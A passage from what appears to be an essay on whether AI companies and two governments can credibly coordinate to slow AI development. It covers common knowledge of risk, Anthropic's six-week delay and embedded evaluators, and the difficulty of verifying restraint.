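| Each side has said that AI could be very dangerous | Common knowledge | Common knowledge, but Trump has also said the opposite |
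| Each believes the danger is great enough to justify slowing down | Stated openly, but others doubt their motives | Not established |
| Each would rather hold back together than race ahead alone | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Each expects the other to hold back | Not established | No |
| Each can check what the other is doing | Just beginning | No |

The companies have come closest to common knowledge. Before September, an executive who favoured a slower pace could not be sure that the heads of rival companies did too. Now they have all said so publicly, and each knows that the others have heard it. But Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed only a general aim. They did not say how much they would slow down or what they would do if others did not.

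They may also distrust one another's competence. Benton described safety researchers who feel their companies are trapped in a race because, if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. If employees at rival companies all believe this about one another, each company has a reason to stay ahead.

Amodei's position shows how hard it is to make a promise of restraint believable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and if Anthropic stopped alone, the others would continue. A rival might therefore doubt that Anthropic would stop. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, so he may never face the choice. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

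A company can build trust by holding back first, as long as others can see that it is doing so and it can't easily change course. Anthropic's six-week delay only partly meets these conditions, because the company announced the delay itself and could make up some of the lost time by working faster later. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic have now begun work, and its next delay could be more persuasive if they report publicly on when training starts and how quickly it proceeds. OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators.

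The two governments have nothing comparable. Amodei acknowledges that verifying an international agreement would be a serious challenge, and neither country has offered to let the other's inspectors into its AI companies. Either government could use the incident channel to report an accident, but not to find out whether the other had slowed down.
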